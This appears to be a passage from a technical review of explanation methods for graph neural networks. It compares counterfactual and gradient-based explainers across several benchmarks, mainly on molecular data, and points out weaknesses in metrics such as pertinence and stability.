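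One test of whether the edited graphs could be real molecules was to count how many were still connected. On the mutagenicity data, about 233 of the graphs from Bajaj's RCExplainer were expected to be connected, based on the original molecules, but only 70 were. For CF², about 207 were expected to be connected and none were. The AIDS data showed the same pattern, although the result for CF² seems to rest on only about two molecules. On MUTAG, the differences were not statistically significant.

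This mostly results from deleting bonds. Removing any bond outside a ring splits a molecule in two, so an explainer that makes a single deletion can keep the molecule connected only by opening a ring. A graph that passes the connectivity test can still be chemically invalid if an atom has too many bonds.

### CastX's reruns of Gem and RC-Explainer

The CastX paper (2026) compares Gem and RC-Explainer on the three datasets from RC-Explainer's original experiments. These are the areas under the accuracy curve, with the results from Wang and colleagues' paper for comparison:

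| | Mutagenicity | REDDIT-MULTI-5K | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gem, CastX paper | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| RC-Explainer, CastX paper | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| RC-Explainer, original | 0.964 | 0.521 | 0.901 |
| GNNExplainer, CastX paper | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| GNNExplainer, RC-Explainer paper | 0.872 | 0.429 | 0.802 |

RC-Explainer beat Gem on all three datasets. Its scores were five or six points lower than Wang and colleagues originally reported on the molecules and scene graphs, and about the same on the Reddit networks. Yu and colleagues, who ran this comparison, developed the competing method CastX. They describe tuning CastX's settings but not those of the older methods. They also tested on 20% of each dataset, whereas Wang and colleagues used 10%.

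Gem did slightly better than GNNExplainer on the molecules and worse on the scene graphs. The area under the curve understates the difference on molecules because it includes large explanations, which usually preserve the prediction whichever method is used. When explanations contained 20% of the edges, Gem's preserved the prediction for 89% of molecules and GNNExplainer's for 65%. In Lin and colleagues' own experiments, the two methods performed almost equally when explanations contained half of the edges.

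Some of the baseline figures may not come from new runs. Twelve areas and contrastivity scores for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer appear in both papers, and ten of them match to two decimal places. The other two are GNNExplainer's areas on the molecules and the Reddit networks. So many matches would be surprising if Yu and colleagues had repeated every experiment with a different test set.

### Gradient methods in *Measuring What Matters*

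In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight explainers without using reference explanations. Six are gradient or backpropagation methods: Saliency, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The other two, GNNExplainer and GraphMask, learn masks.

The benchmark, published in July 2026, has four measures:

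- Stability is the similarity of the scores when the explainer runs twice on the same input.
- Effective compactness is the number of changes, in order of importance, needed to flip the prediction. It stops at 100, and lower is better.
- Pertinence is how often changes in the explainer's order lower the output more than the same number of changes in a random order.
- Time is how long the explainer takes to run.

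For edges, the changes are deletions. If $C(k)$ is the network's output after $k$ deletions and $K$ is the effective compactness, the pertinence against one random order is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[C_{\text{explainer}}(k) < C_{\text{random}}(k)\big]$$

Nerini and colleagues explained predictions about nodes and edges on five datasets, using two-layer GCNs and graph attention networks. They generated about two million explanations. These are some of their edge results:

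| | Pertinence, node classification | Pertinence, edge classification | Compactness, node classification | Seconds, edge classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 0.83 | 38.4 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.84 | 37.0 | 0.73 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.63 | 42.1 | 0.02 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.54 | 42.8 | 1.75 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.31 | 61.4 | 12.43 |

Input×Gradient multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to it. It beat both mask methods on these measures with a small fraction of the computation. Integrated Gradients, which averages slopes along a path from a baseline to the actual input, was only slightly better but much slower. Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient as the default.

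If an edge's input value is 1, Input×Gradient's score for that edge is just the gradient. Saliency normally uses the gradient's absolute value, so it can rank an edge that counts against the prediction as highly as one that supports it. This may be why Saliency scored lower.

Nerini and colleagues suggest that gradient methods did better because they have access to the network's weights, while GNNExplainer relies on random perturbations. But GNNExplainer also uses the target network's gradients to tune its mask. Another possible reason is that the benchmark tests necessity by deleting the most important edges first, whereas GNNExplainer looks for edges that preserve the prediction when the rest are deleted.

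Gradient methods did much worse in Wang and colleagues' sufficiency test. With 10% of the edges, explanations from a plain gradient score kept the prediction for only 56.8% of molecules, the lowest of the seven methods compared. Grad-CAM did little better on molecules, though it did well on the scene graphs. Nerini and colleagues didn't test Gem or RC-Explainer and didn't cover graph classification, so their results can't settle whether a gradient method that takes little compute could replace either one. They also left out SubgraphX and PGExplainer, because they required each explainer to handle every task, score both edges and features, and have an explicit open-source licence.

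### Problems with pertinence and stability scores

Pertinence counts ties as failures, which can penalise a perfect explanation. In nitromethane, deleting either nitrogen–oxygen bond lowers the output to 0.40 and flips the prediction, so the best possible ranking has an effective compactness of 1. A random order also starts with one of these bonds two-thirds of the time, which produces a tie. The explainer beats the random order only when that order starts with the carbon–nitrogen bond, so its pertinence is 1/3. Nerini and colleagues treat 0.5 as the level of a random explanation and advise rejecting anything below it, although they acknowledge that ties can lower the score.

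The stability scores are also much higher than those in GNNX-Bench. GNNExplainer's edge scores had a stability of 0.96 to 0.99, compared with similarities of 0.18 to 0.80 for its top ten edges in GNNX-Bench. The datasets and tasks differ, but so do the formulas. Nerini and colleagues scale each list of edge scores to length 1 and calculate

$$1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_2 \rVert_2}{2}$$

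Suppose one run gives two edges scores of 0.51 and 0.49, and the next run reverses them. The stability is 0.98, but if the explanation keeps only the top edge, the Jaccard similarity between the two runs' explanations is 0. A perfect stability score also does not prove faithfulness. An explainer that always listed edges in the order of the data file would score 1 without running the network.

### Evidence from people

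GNNX-Bench contains a little evidence about what experts want. For one mutagenic molecule, Bajaj's RCExplainer flipped the prediction by deleting a single bond, while CF² deleted three, removing the whole nitro group. RCExplainer's answer was better by the benchmark's size measure, but Kosan and colleagues report that several chemists they spoke to preferred CF²'s. For a second molecule, CF² proposed a change that broke the rules of chemical bonding.

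They found a similar mismatch for sufficient subgraphs. RCExplainer's explanation of the first molecule was compact and did well on the statistics, but they judged that it would mean little to an expert. CF²'s explanation overlapped most with the nitro group and its carbon ring, the known cause of the molecule's mutagenicity, though the network didn't necessarily use that cause to make its prediction.

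These were informal conversations about examples, and Kosan and colleagues don't give the number of chemists or the questions they asked. A stronger test would show people explanations and measure whether they could predict the network's output on new molecules. GNNX-Bench, the CastX experiments and *Measuring What Matters* all lack such a test. Nerini and colleagues, several of whom work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, built a tool that turns edge and feature scores into sentences for customers and auditors. They did not include the tool in their benchmark, and they leave the comparison of explanations with expert knowledge to future work.
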